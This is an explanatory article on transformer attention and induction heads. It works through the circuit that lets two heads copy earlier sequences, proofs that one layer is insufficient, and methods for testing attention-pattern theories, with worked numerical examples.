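# Induction heads in transformers, and how theories of attention patterns are built and tested

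## How an attention head decides where to look

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the standard neural network architecture for large language models (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2025). A head carries information from earlier positions in a text to the current one. At each position, it spreads a fixed total of attention over what came before, and this spread is its attention pattern. These patterns are easy to plot, and researchers have done so since about 2019, but it is much harder to explain why a particular head has the pattern it has. The best-studied explanation concerns the induction head, which finds an earlier copy of the current word and attends to whatever followed it.

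### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) analyzes small models with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. In these models, "Ralph" with a space in front of it is a single token, while "Ralph" at the start of a paragraph is split into "R" and "alph". Given the tokens so far, a model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers it learns, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. To write text, a program draws a token from these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again.

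Inside the model, every position in the text has its own vector, a list of anything from a few hundred to tens of thousands of numbers. Researchers call it the residual stream. It begins as an embedding, a learned vector for the token at that position, and then passes up through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part, and each part adds its output to the vector. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of models, write the step as

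h(layer ℓ) = h(layer ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

At any depth, the residual stream is the original embedding plus everything earlier layers have added. The formula leaves out normalisation, a rescaling step that complicates the algebra but doesn't change this description much.

The MLP processes each position separately, so only attention can move information between positions. Without attention, a model could predict the next token only from the current one. It might learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack", but little more. Each layer runs many heads in parallel and sums their outputs. GPT-2 small, an early model that researchers still use, has 144 heads, and Mistral-7B has 1,024.

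### One head, step by step

Take a head working at position i, and some position j that it might attend to. Write x_i and x_j for the residual-stream vectors at the two positions. The head has four matrices, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O, which stay fixed once training ends. It multiplies x_i by W_Q to get a query, q_i, and it multiplies x_j by W_K to get a key, k_j. Queries and keys are short vectors, often of 64 or 128 numbers. The textbook *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) glosses the query as the information position i seeks and the key as the information position j offers. The attention score is their dot product: multiply the two vectors number by number and add up the results. Written out in full, it is

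score(i, j) = q_iᵀ k_j = x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j

The two matrices are the same for every text, so the score varies only with x_i and x_j. Any information that gives one position a higher score than another must already be in those two vectors, put there by the embedding or an earlier layer. Suppose a head reliably picks out names that follow a title such as "Aunt" or "Mr." Some earlier layer must have recorded that a title came before the name, most simply at the name's own position. Explaining why a head attends to a position therefore requires finding out what the two vectors contain and how the head matches them.

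In many current models, the score also depends on the distance between i and j, a qualification that *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) makes in a note. These models use rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position before the dot product. Different pairs of dimensions rotate at different speeds. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) explains that the fast pairs complete a rotation every few tokens and distinguish neighbouring tokens, while the slow pairs take thousands of tokens and distinguish only regions of a document.

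The model divides every score by the square root of the number of entries in the key vector. Dot products of vectors with many entries tend to be large, and large scores would push the softmax, a later step, into a range where training hardly changes the model's weights. A causal mask then discards the scores for all positions after i, because the model could otherwise read the token it is being trained to predict.

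The next step is the softmax, which turns the remaining scores into weights that add up to one. It raises the number e to the power of each score and divides by the total. Say the text so far is a marker for the beginning of the text, followed by "the dog barked", and the head is working at "barked". With invented scores, the sum looks like this:

| Position | Score | e to that power | Weight | Weight if "dog" scored 1 |
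|---|---|---|---|---|
| beginning marker | 2 | 7.39 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| the | 0 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| dog | 3 | 20.09 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| barked | 1 | 2.72 | 0.09 | 0.20 |

The last column repeats the calculation with a poorer match at "dog". The marker's score is 2 in both cases, but its weight more than doubles. This happens because each weight depends on the scores for all the positions, while a score involves only two positions. Kamath and colleagues consider this a limitation of their method, which explains scores. Explaining why a head attended to one token may also require explaining why it didn't attend to the others.

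Finally, the head multiplies each x_j by W_V to get a value, v_j, and averages the values using the attention weights. In the first case, the average is 0.64 of the value at "dog", 0.24 of the value at the marker, and small amounts of the other two. The head multiplies this average by W_O and adds the product to the residual stream at "barked", where later layers can then use some information about the dog.

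A head's attention weights must add up to one, so it cannot attend to nothing. When no other token is relevant, heads in trained models attend to an attention sink, a token of little meaning that is usually the first in the sequence. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that almost 80 per cent of all attention in a typical prompt to Llama 405B goes to the first token, and Oskin puts the share on sinks in Mistral-7B at 60 per cent. One head in the first layer of Gemma 7B attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the beginning marker. The marker's value vector is the smallest of those Barbero and colleagues plotted for this head, so attending to it adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

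Sink attention does seem to be a way of switching a head off, which means that a large part of any raw attention plot shows heads doing very little. Oskin took the attention that heads had placed on sinks and spread it evenly over the 64 most recent tokens. This hurt the model's predictions more than silencing the heads did, at both layers he tried. Barbero and colleagues argue that idling also keeps a deep network from blurring positions together by repeatedly averaging across them. When they changed a single word in Gemma 7B's input, from "greatest" to "best", the vectors at other positions changed far more without the beginning marker than with it.

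### Where to attend and what to carry

Elhage and colleagues regrouped this arithmetic in a way that most later work has adopted. If A_ij is the weight from i to j, the head's output at position i is

output(i) = sum over j of A_ij · W_O W_V x_j

The matrices W_Q and W_K always act as a pair, called the QK circuit, which determines the attention weights A_ij and so where the head attends. W_V and W_O also act as a pair, called the OV circuit, which determines what the head moves from a position it attends to. The OV circuit doesn't depend on the query, so the head sends the same vector from "dog" to every later token that attends to it, scaled by the attention weight.

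This independence can make a head raise the probability of wrong completions. Elhage and colleagues found that a single head in a one-layer model could help complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". From either "in" or "at", the head attends back to "keep", and the OV circuit then raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay". The OV circuit has no information about which of the two words is attending, so the head also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Most heads in these one-layer models did something simpler and copied, raising the probability of whatever token they attended to. Copying is a primitive form of in-context learning, in which earlier parts of the current text improve a model's predictions with no change to its weights.

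Elhage and colleagues proposed a thought experiment to show that the two circuits can be studied separately. One runs the model on a text and records every head's attention pattern, then runs it again with those patterns frozen, ignoring whatever the queries and keys now produce. In a model that has only attention layers, the scores for the next token become a linear function of the input tokens, so one can calculate each token's contribution by addition. Researchers have since used frozen patterns to trace information through much larger models.

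However, the trace takes the attention pattern as given, and sometimes the pattern is what needs explaining. Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, what year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The model chose B. With the patterns frozen, the trace led from the letter B in the list of options to the letter B in the answer. This is correct but explains almost nothing, because the answer depended on the model attending to B instead of A or C, and the trace doesn't show why it did. In *Progress on Attention*, an informal account of experiments at Anthropic, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues call understanding why models attend where they do "the core remaining problem".

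A head's QK and OV circuits are separate in the algebra, but the same experiments give some reason to think that training fits them to each other. Jermyn and colleagues trained substitutes for an attention layer, built from many small units. In one version, the units learned what information to move and where to move it at the same time. In another, they learned what to represent first and the movement afterwards. The second version was harder to interpret, and over most of the range tested it imitated the layer either no better than the first or much worse.

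A theory of either circuit has to describe what the vectors contain. Much recent work does this with features, which are directions in the model's activations that represent a recognisable property, such as "the last token was Aunt". Barez and colleagues say a feature should both predict the property and change the model's behaviour accordingly when an experimenter increases or decreases it. If x_i and x_j are sums of features, the score between them is a sum over pairs of features, and QK attribution lists those pairs by the size of their contributions. High scores arise when features in the query and the key align, according to *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*.

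### What a theory of an attention pattern must supply

Barez and colleagues argue that testing a model's behaviour provides evidence only about the inputs tested. A test can confirm that a model has an ability but cannot show that it lacks one, and a right answer does not reveal how the model got there. The multiple-choice model's heads might attend to B because earlier layers have marked 1945 as correct, or because they favour the middle option and will fail on the next question. To distinguish these explanations, a theory has to predict the attention pattern on new text, identify what computes the pattern, and specify how much of the head's behaviour it covers.

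In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) tested explanations of attention heads by how well they predict attention patterns. They recorded the patterns of every head in several models on a collection of simple stories, then had another language model write Python programs to reproduce each pattern from the text alone. They measured overlap by taking the smaller of the real and predicted weights for every pair of positions, and dividing the sum of these by the sum of the larger weights. A perfect prediction scores 1. In the worked example above, a program that put all the attention from "barked" on "dog" would score 0.64 divided by 1.36, or 0.47. On held-out stories, the best program for each head averaged 0.69 in GPT-2 small, 0.74 in TinyLlama-1.1B and 0.79 in Llama-3B. These scores are good but somewhat flattering, because for a substantial share of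 GPT-2's heads the successful program mainly predicts an attention sink on the first token.

Explaining individual examples cannot replace such a test. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026), a paper on a tool for inspecting heads, describes a head that connects the two tokens of a year, attending from "776" back to "1" in 1776. QK attributions on individual years were consistent with the head doing this for every year from 1000 to 1999. However, testing each year in that range showed strong attention only up to 1986.

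A rule can also predict a head's attention well without describing the mechanism. The programs of Hayes and colleagues could use standard grammar-analysis software, which the heads they imitate do not contain. To explain what computes a pattern, we have to identify what information x_i and x_j contain, which earlier components wrote it there, and how the QK circuit matches one to the other. Changing the supposed cause should also change the attention. The cause may not be apparent from the tokens themselves. In a text about a trip to Zambia, Luger and colleagues found a head attending strongly from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unremarkable "a". An earlier head had written features related to Zambia at that "a", and the later head was responding, at least in part, to the mismatch between the two countries. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87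 to 0.08.

Coverage is the requirement researchers most easily neglect when they build a theory of a head, because studying a head on one task shows only what it does on that task. The head that joins up years also links the pieces of long words and attends from one line break to an earlier one. Oskin sorted the attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B, on passages from four novels, into twelve operations, such as attending to the previous token. Excluding attention to sinks, the median head's largest operation accounted for 23 per cent of its attention. By this measure, an accurate description of a typical head's main operation would leave out about three quarters of its attention.

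Coverage can also be measured by how well a model predicts text when programs replace its attention patterns, which may matter more to a researcher than attention weight. Hayes and colleagues therefore tested their programs this way. Replacing the patterns of a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16 per cent on average. But they replaced the best-matched heads first, and in TinyLlama, deleting those heads did no more damage than replacing their patterns until about a quarter were gone. For such heads, a harmless replacement is weak evidence that the program has captured anything the model was using.

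## The induction head: what it does and how two heads produce it

Elhage and colleagues first described induction heads in December 2021, in small models with two layers of attention and no MLPs. An induction head follows a rule that researchers write as

[A][B] … [A] → [B]

For any two tokens A and B, if B came straight after A earlier in the text and the current token is A again, an induction head raises the probability that B comes next. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, give the example "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". At the second "cat", an induction head raises the probability of "sat". Once "sat" is in the text, the head favours "on", and then "the", so it can help a model repeat a whole passage one token at a time.

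The name comes from inductive reasoning, in which one infers the next case from past ones. If B followed A before, it will probably follow A again. The inference can be wrong. In a Harry Potter passage that Olsson and colleagues use, "Mrs" comes before "Dursley" twice and then before "Potter", so an induction head at the third "Mrs" would favour "Dursley".

From the second "cat", the head attends to "sat" rather than to the first "cat". Because of the causal mask, the vector at the first "cat" depends only on the text up to that point, so it cannot encode that "sat" came next. To copy "sat", the head has to attend to a position that holds it.

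*Some common confusion about induction heads* points out that the term has two definitions. Elhage and colleagues defined induction heads by their mechanism in small models. Olsson and colleagues defined them by behaviour, because they wanted to study larger models, whose weights are much harder to read. Under their definition, an induction head reading a repeated sequence of random tokens attends to the token after the earlier copy of the current token, and makes that token more likely as the next prediction. A head can meet this definition even if its mechanism is unknown. Usage also differs on whether the name refers to one head or two. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a pair of heads that work together, while Olsson and colleagues reserve it for the second head of the pair.

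### Two heads in sequence

An attention score depends only on the vectors at the two positions involved, so for the second A to attend to B, the vector at B must contain information that A came before it. B's embedding can't provide this because it is the same wherever B appears. In the standard circuit, a head in an earlier layer adds this information.

This earlier head is a previous-token head. From every position, it attends to the position just before, which requires only positional information. At B it attends to A, and its OV circuit writes A's identity into B's residual stream. Quanta Magazine (2022) describes this as annotating each word with information about the word before it. The head does this whether or not the preceding token ever recurs.

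The induction head is in a later layer than the previous-token head. At the second A, its query encodes A's identity, which comes from the ordinary token embedding. Its key at each position encodes the identity of the preceding token, which the previous-token head wrote there. The key at B therefore encodes A and matches the query, so the head attends to B. Its OV circuit then reads B's own identity, not that of the preceding token, and writes a vector that raises the probability of B as the next token.

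The mark that the previous-token head leaves at B has to differ from A's ordinary embedding. If the head simply added that embedding, the vector at B would be the sum of the two tokens' embeddings, the same as if B had come before A. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) describes how the head's OV circuit avoids this by remapping A's embedding to a new vector, nearly perpendicular to all the ordinary embeddings. A later head can then read the current token and the previous token separately.

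Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement K-composition, because an earlier head's output feeds the keys of a later head. In Q-composition, the earlier output feeds the queries. Both change where the later head attends, while a third type, V-composition, changes only what information it carries. Two heads joined by V-composition behave much like a single head that moves information twice. In small two-layer models, Elhage and colleagues found that composition mainly served to form induction heads.

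*How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that two layers with one head each, and no MLPs, are enough to implement the basic induction rule. In that construction, the first layer selects tokens by position alone, and the second selects them by comparing tokens, regardless of how far apart they are.

### The term that does the matching

The circuit can be derived from the formula for an attention score. Write e_j for the embedding of the token at position j, and W_OV(prev) for the OV circuit of the previous-token head. Suppose that this head puts all its attention on the preceding position, and leave out every other head and normalisation. After the first layer, the residual stream at j is

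x_j = e_j + W_OV(prev) e_(j−1)

The current position i has the same form, with e_i and e_(i−1). Writing W_QK for the induction head's W_Qᵀ W_K, its score is x_iᵀ W_QK x_j. Each of the two vectors is a sum of two parts, so multiplying out gives four terms. Each term compares a different pair of tokens, and would produce a different attention pattern if it dominated the score and gave high values to identical tokens:

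| Term | Tokens it compares | Where the head would attend |
|---|---|---|
| e_iᵀ W_QK e_j | the current token and the token at j | earlier copies of the current token |
| e_iᵀ W_QK W_OV(prev) e_(j−1) | the current token and the token before j | tokens that came after those copies |
| (W_OV(prev) e_(i−1))ᵀ W_QK e_j | the token before the current one and the token at j | earlier copies of the token before the current one |
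| (W_OV(prev) e_(i−1))ᵀ W_QK W_OV(prev) e_(j−1) | the token before the current one and the token before j | tokens that came after those copies |

The second row is the induction rule. It contains e_(j−1), the token before the one that the head attends to. Elhage and colleagues call this shift of the key by one position the "central trick". They write the term as Id ⊗ A^(h−1) ⊗ W, where W is W_QK W_OV(prev). Id leaves the query's information in place, A^(h−1) moves the key's information forward by one position, and W compares the two. For a head to work as an induction head, this term has to outweigh the other three, and W has to give a higher value to two identical tokens than to two different ones.

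The token at j doesn't appear in the second row. Olsson and colleagues note that B's identity has almost no effect on whether the head attends to B, and matters only to the OV circuit once the head does, so the rule can work for a B that has never followed A in training.

It is less obvious that the rule should work for every A, because W has to recognise each token's mark. Bietti and colleagues treat such a matrix as an associative memory, a sum of pairs that each link one vector to another. Here, each pair would link a token's embedding to that token's mark. They trained two-layer models on sequences of characters with the letter statistics of Shakespeare, except for a few trigger characters. Each trigger was always followed by the same character within a sequence, but that character changed from sequence to sequence. The trained head followed the induction rule only for the triggers when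 all sequences had the same ones, but for any repeated character when the triggers varied. This suggests that the weights store a match for the tokens that were useful to match in training, and that a head looks general when these include nearly all tokens.

### A worked example

This example uses a vocabulary of four tokens (a start marker, A, B and C) and the text start, A, B, C, A. The induction head is working at the last A. Each token has a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the place assigned to that token and 0 elsewhere. Each position has eight numbers, the first four for its own token and the last four for the mark that identifies the previous token. The previous-token head copies the first four numbers at each position into the last four at the next.

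The induction head's query is the first four numbers at the current position, multiplied by 5, the match strength. Its key at each position j is the last four numbers there. Their dot product is 5 when the current token equals the token before j, and 0 otherwise. The other three terms of the expansion are zero because the query excludes the marks and the key contains only the marks. Here, 5 is the score after the usual division by the square root of the key's length.

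| Position | Own token | Mark | Score | e to that power | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | none | 0 | 1.00 | 0.007 |
| 1 | A | start | 0 | 1.00 | 0.007 |
| 2 | B | A | 5 | 148.41 | 0.974 |
| 3 | C | B | 0 | 1.00 | 0.007 |
| 4 | A | C | 0 | 1.00 | 0.007 |

B gets e⁵ / (e⁵ + 4), or about 0.97, of the attention. If the OV circuit copies the first four numbers at each position, the head's output is 0.97 times the vector for B, plus about 0.01 times the vector for A and smaller amounts of the vectors for C and the start marker. This moves the model's prediction strongly towards B.

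The circuit tolerates some imprecision. If the previous-token head put a fifth of its attention on the start marker, the A in B's mark would shrink to 0.8 and the score to 4, but B would still get 0.93 of the attention. Real models have far too many tokens for one-hot vectors, so Bietti and colleagues use random vectors instead. The dot product of two such vectors is typically about 1 divided by the square root of the number of entries, above or below zero, or an eighth for queries and keys of 64 numbers. With a match strength of 5, unrelated tokens would score around 0.6 above or below zero, which is small beside a true match's score of 5.

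At the same score, B gets less attention in a longer text. With 1,000 tokens and one match, a score of 5 gives B only 13 per cent of the attention, because the 999 other positions each add 1 to the softmax denominator. The score would have to rise to about 10.5 to bring B back to 97 per cent.

In effect, the example has three adjustable quantities: how strongly the first head attends to the previous position, how strongly the second head matches, and how strongly the output favours the retrieved token. Muşat and colleagues trained a simplified two-layer model to label an item using earlier item-label pairs. When they allowed only three numbers to change, corresponding to these quantities, an induction head still formed, slightly sooner than in the full model.

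Now suppose the text has no earlier copy of the current token, as in start, A, B, C, D. Every score at D is 0 and the softmax gives each position 0.2, so the head would write an equal mix of what it reads from all five positions. Elhage and colleagues found that trained induction heads instead attend to the first token and do nothing when there is no match. The example can reproduce this if the start marker always scores 3, whatever the query. (Such a fixed preference belongs to the first row of the expansion, which depends on the token at j itself.) At D, the marker would then get 0.83 of the attention. This preference would also slightly weaken the head when there is a match. In the original text, the marker would take some attention from B, whose weight would fall from 0.97 to 0.87.

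The rule is ambiguous when the current token has two earlier copies. In the sequence start, A, B, A, C, A, both B and C follow an A, so both score 5 and each gets 0.49 of the attention. If B had followed A twice and C once, about two thirds of the attention would go to the Bs. The basic circuit estimates how often each token has followed A in the current text, which is useful when the next token is partly random. *Attention with Markov* reports that, when trained on sequences in which each token depends only on the one before, models with two or more layers consistently develop induction heads to make such estimates.

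Other versions of the rule choose one copy. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), which constructs transformers for particular tasks, notes that the variants need slightly different solutions. Real heads also vary. In *Not all induction heads are created equal*, Saanum and Schulz (2025) repeated a phrase from *Richard III* seven times and examined the induction heads in one layer of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B model. One head attended mainly to the latest repetition, another to the first, and a third spread its attention roughly evenly. Only the third distributed its attention as the basic circuit would, though it turned out to match on more than a single token. The other two must also favor late or early positions.

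### Why one layer is not enough

In an ordinary one-layer model, no earlier head exists to write the mark. When a head computes its scores, the vector at B contains B's embedding and perhaps its position, and the vector at the second A contains the same information about A. As Muşat and colleagues point out, the two have nothing in common to match. Compare these two texts:

start, A, B, C, D, A

start, C, B, A, D, A

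By the induction rule, B should come next in the first text and D in the second. But B and D are at the same positions in both texts. A one-layer head therefore gives B the same score in both texts, and does the same for D, so it cannot favour B in one and D in the other.

This argument covers a single head's choice of where to attend, but a one-layer model might find the answer in a roundabout way. It could use many heads to collect a record of which token stood where, and leave the rest of the work to the calculation after attention. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved how large such a model would have to be. In their version of the task, the model must return the token after the most recent earlier copy, or a special symbol if there is none. For a one-layer model with h heads, vectors of m numbers and p bits of precision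 per number, they proved that

h × m × p = Ω(n)

The product has to grow at least in proportion to n, the length of the text. A two-layer model can do the task with a fixed number of heads and a fixed vector length, as long as the precision grows with the logarithm of n and the vocabulary is no larger than n. A one-layer model therefore has to be exponentially larger.

The proof converts a one-layer model into a way of sending messages. Suppose Alice has a string of k bits, and Bob has a position in the string, which Alice doesn't know. Alice sends Bob a single message, and he must use it to work out the bit at his position. Her message needs at least k bits for Bob to always succeed.

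Let Alice's bits be 1, 0, 1 and Bob's number be 2. Together they define the text

0, 1, ?, 0, 0, 1, ?

Alice's bits are in the second, fourth and sixth places. Bob puts a question mark before the bit he wants, a 0 before each of the others, and another question mark at the end. The token after the first question mark is the bit he wants, here 0, so a model that can do the induction task can find that bit.

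In a one-layer model, each head's output at the final question mark is a weighted average over positions. Each position's contribution depends only on its own token, its place and the final question mark, which Alice and Bob both know. Alice can therefore add up the contributions from her positions and send Bob only the totals. For each head, she sends a vector of m numbers and one number for the total weight, each taking about p bits. Bob adds the contributions from his own positions and gets the model's answer. The message length is proportional to h × m × p, and the message must contain at least k = (n − 1)/2 bits. With two layers this scheme fails, because a previous-token head makes the vectors at Alice's positions depend on Bob's tokens, so she can't compute her totals without knowing his tokens.

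The proof allows any calculation after the attention layer, so adding an MLP there would not help. However, the theorem concerns how size must grow with length, and it does not rule out one-layer solutions at ordinary lengths. The small models that Olsson and colleagues trained have 12 heads per layer, vectors of 768 numbers and texts of up to 8,192 tokens. At 16 bits per number, h × m × p is about 147,000, which is 18 times the maximum text length, so the theorem cannot explain why one-layer models of that size fail.

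Training results suggest that a single layer of practical size is poorly suited to learning the induction rule, even where no theorem forbids it. Olsson and colleagues never saw an induction head form in an ordinary one-layer model, although one could form after they changed the architecture to mix each key with the key before it. On the trigger task, counting only triggers that had already appeared in the sequence, Bietti and colleagues' two-layer models predicted the successor correctly over 99 per cent of the time with fixed triggers and 95 per cent with varying ones. One-layer models were correct around 55 per cent of the time.

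One-layer models learn a cruder way of copying. Elhage and colleagues describe their heads in terms of skip-trigrams, such as "keep … in mind", which consist of an earlier token, the current token after a gap, and a next token that the head makes more or less likely. In a copying skip-trigram, the first and third tokens are the same, which gives the rule [B] … [A] → [B]. The head attends from A to earlier tokens that could plausibly come after A, and raises their probability. Suppose each name is one token, and a text mentions "Mrs Dursley and Mr Potter" before reaching "Mrs" again. A copying head would favour both "Dursley" and "Potter", since either can follow "Mrs", whereas an induction head would favour only "Dursley", which followed "Mrs" earlier.

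Some skip-trigrams resemble induction because they seem to complete a name from an earlier mention. For names that are sometimes split, such as "Ralph", Elhage and colleagues found heads that attend from "R" back to an earlier, unsplit " Ralph" and raise the probability of "alph". But the weights must already link "R", " Ralph" and "alph", and each such name needs its own links. An induction head can complete a pair of tokens that has appeared only once, a few lines earlier.

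*What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two-layer transformers can also represent versions of the induction rule that match on any fixed number of preceding tokens.

### A design that passes on positions

An induction head can also be built without K-composition with a previous-token head. Olsson and colleagues report evidence of a second mechanism in GPT-2, which they call "pointer arithmetic". At the second A, the earlier head attends back to the first A and copies that token's position into the current residual stream. The later head's query shifts this position forward by one, and the head attends to the token there. In the worked example, the first A is at position 1, so the earlier head writes "position 1" at the last token. The later head's query becomes "position 2", and the head attends to B, which is at that position.

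In symbols, let p_j be a vector that encodes position j, and suppose the model adds it to the embedding, so that x_j = e_j + p_j. If the earlier copy is at k, the important term of the later head's score is

(W_OV(copy) p_k)ᵀ W_QK p_j

where W_OV(copy) is the OV circuit of the earlier head. This is Q-composition, since the earlier head's output enters on the query side. The term has to be largest when j is k + 1.

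Fixed matrices can add one to a position if the position vectors have a suitable form. In a sinusoidal encoding, the vector for position j consists of pairs of numbers such as cos(ωj) and sin(ωj), which give a point on a circle at angle ωj. Moving forward by one position turns the point by the angle ω, wherever it started, so a single rotation matrix works for every position. GPT-2 learned its position vectors in training, but according to *Induction heads—illustrated*, a guide to the circuit, learned position vectors can develop a sinusoidal structure too.

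| | Previous-token design | Pointer design |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier head attends | from B to the first A | from the second A to the first A |
| What it writes | A's identity, at B | the first A's position, at the second A |
| Effect on the later head | changes its keys | changes its queries |
| Position in the residual stream | not needed | needed |

In both designs the later head attends from the second A to B, so a plot of its attention cannot distinguish them. Ablating the earlier head at a single position could, because ablating it only at B would disable the first design and leave the second intact, while ablating it only at the second A would do the reverse. The designs should also differ somewhat when A has occurred several times. The first marks each successor of A separately, but the second has to combine several positions into one vector at the current token, which weakens the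 signal for each position.

The choice of position encoding limits which design a model can use. The previous-token design needs only a head that can attend one position back, and *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) shows how to build it with either absolute encodings, which label each position, or relative ones, which represent distances. The pointer design needs position information in the residual stream, because its earlier head has to move that information from one token to another through its OV circuit. GPT-2 puts it there by adding position vectors to the embeddings.

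Models with rotary encoding apply it only to queries and keys, which keeps positions out of the residual stream. The models of Elhage and colleagues and of Olsson and colleagues do the same by adding position vectors just before computing queries and keys. As a result, none of these models can use the pointer design directly. *Induction heads—illustrated* says that transformers seem able to work out positions for themselves and could in theory use the result as a pointer, though its author knew of no evidence that any model does.

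## Evidence from attention patterns on ordinary and random text

### One paragraph of Harry Potter

The published case for induction heads starts with a plot of attention on a single paragraph from the opening of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*. Elhage and colleagues ran a two-layer model on the paragraph and examined a few second-layer heads, which they chose because the weights showed an unusually strong connection to one first-layer head. These heads often attended to earlier instances of the token that came next. The names "Dursley" and "Potters" show this well because the model reads each as several tokens. From the first token of a name, an induction head can attend to the second token of an earlier mention.

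The next token isn't yet in the input when a head computes its scores, so the head can't be matching on it. Elhage and colleagues proposed the induction rule as the explanation. For one of these heads, they also plotted the effect of its output on the logit of the token that actually followed. (A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before a softmax turns these scores into probabilities.)

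A single famous paragraph is weak evidence for a general rule, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledged. In English text, the same attention pattern could have other explanations. The copying heads of one-layer models also attend from "Mrs" to "Dursley", simply because "Dursley" often follows "Mrs". A head might also favour names, or the model might have seen the passage in training.

### Value-weighted patterns

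Attention sinks also clutter raw attention plots, where they look just as bright as real matches. Elhage and colleagues therefore plotted value-weighted patterns, an approach that other researchers had also recently introduced. They multiplied each attention weight by the length of the value vector at the attended position:

value-weighted attention(i, j) = A_ij × ‖v_j‖

This measures how large a vector the head moves from each position. Sinks have short value vectors, so they almost disappear.

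The four-token circuit described earlier can show the effect, again with a start marker that always scores 3. Suppose the marker's value vector has length 0.05 and all the others have length 1. The table compares the last position of "start, A, B, C, A", where there is a match, with the last position of "start, A, B, C, D", where there is none.

| Attended position | Raw, with a match | Value-weighted, with a match | Raw, no match | Value-weighted, no match |
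|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0.12 | 0.006 | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| each other position | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The raw weights have one large entry whether or not the head has found a match, but the value-weighted pattern has one only when there is a match. Value-weighting doesn't show what the moved vector does, however, because a long vector can point in a direction that no later layer uses.

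### Repeated random tokens

To rule out explanations based on English, Elhage and colleagues drew a sequence of random tokens from the whole vocabulary and ran the model on that sequence repeated three times. In such text, the model can predict the next token only from what followed the current token earlier. They thought this was probably the hardest possible test of the heads, because the text is nothing like the model's training data.

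The induction theory predicts that the head should attend to the start marker during the first copy of the sequence, because no token has an earlier copy yet. From the second copy on, each token should attend to the token after its earlier copy. If the sequence has N tokens, that position is N − 1 places back, so the attention should form a straight line parallel to the plot's diagonal. In the third copy there are two such positions, N − 1 and 2N − 1 places back, and a head could attend to either or both. The heads did attend to the tokens that were about to recur, which Elhage and colleagues called "pretty strong evidence" for their hypothesis.

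Testing heads on random sequences excludes copying heads, which attend to tokens that could plausibly come next. Olsson and colleagues give this as their reason for defining induction heads on such sequences. The test also excludes a learned table of which tokens follow which, and anything that depends on grammar, topic or memory of a passage, because none of these would favour the right position in random text.

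Attention patterns on random text are consistent with more than one kind of head. On such text, a head that matches the last three tokens behaves almost exactly like one that matches only the current token. Among 25 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, the chance that any token occurs twice is only about 0.6 per cent, so both heads almost always have the same single place to attend. They would differ on prose, where "the" may occur dozens of times on a page. Olsson and colleagues say they often saw heads that match several preceding tokens loosely. A plot of the head's attention also doesn't show which mechanism the head uses, since the previous-token and pointer designs produce the same line.

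### Two scores for one definition

Olsson and colleagues used two measurements to test whether a head is an induction head, because plots can't settle this in a model with a thousand heads. One measures prefix matching, the part of their definition about where the head attends. The other measures copying, the part about how the head affects the prediction. Prefix matching depends on the QK circuit, and copying depends on the OV circuit.

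*Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (2026), which looks for induction heads in speech-recognition systems, writes out the prefix-matching score for a random sequence that appears twice. Put a start marker at position 0, the first copy at positions 1 to N and the second at N + 1 to 2N. If a(t, j) is the attention weight from position t to position j, the score is

PM = 1/(N − 1) × the sum of a(t, t − N + 1) for t from N + 1 to 2N − 1

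Position t − N + 1 comes just after the earlier copy of the token at t. The paper uses N = 50 and averages over 40 sequences.

For a short example, take start, A, B, C, A, B, C, so that N is 3. The sum has two terms, the attention from the second A to the first B and from the second B to the first C. Different heads would score as follows:

| Head | Second A to first B | Second B to first C | Score |
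|---|---|---|---|
| Induction head with match strength 5 | 0.974 | 0.967 | 0.97 |
| The same head, with the start marker scoring 3 | 0.865 | 0.860 | 0.86 |
| Head that spreads its attention evenly | 0.200 | 0.167 | 0.18 |
| Previous-token head | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Head that attends to the earlier copy of the current token | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Head that always attends two places back | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last head gets the best score without doing any matching, because it always attends two places back, which here happens to be N − 1. With a sequence of any other length, its score would fall to 0, so running the test at two lengths is an easy way to exclude such heads.

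If the target were off by one position, the score would also test for a different head, the one in the fifth row. Published descriptions of the target are sometimes inconsistent. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (Doan, Hiraoka and Inui, 2025) first describes the score as attention to copies of the next token, then a few lines later as attention to the earlier occurrence of the current token.

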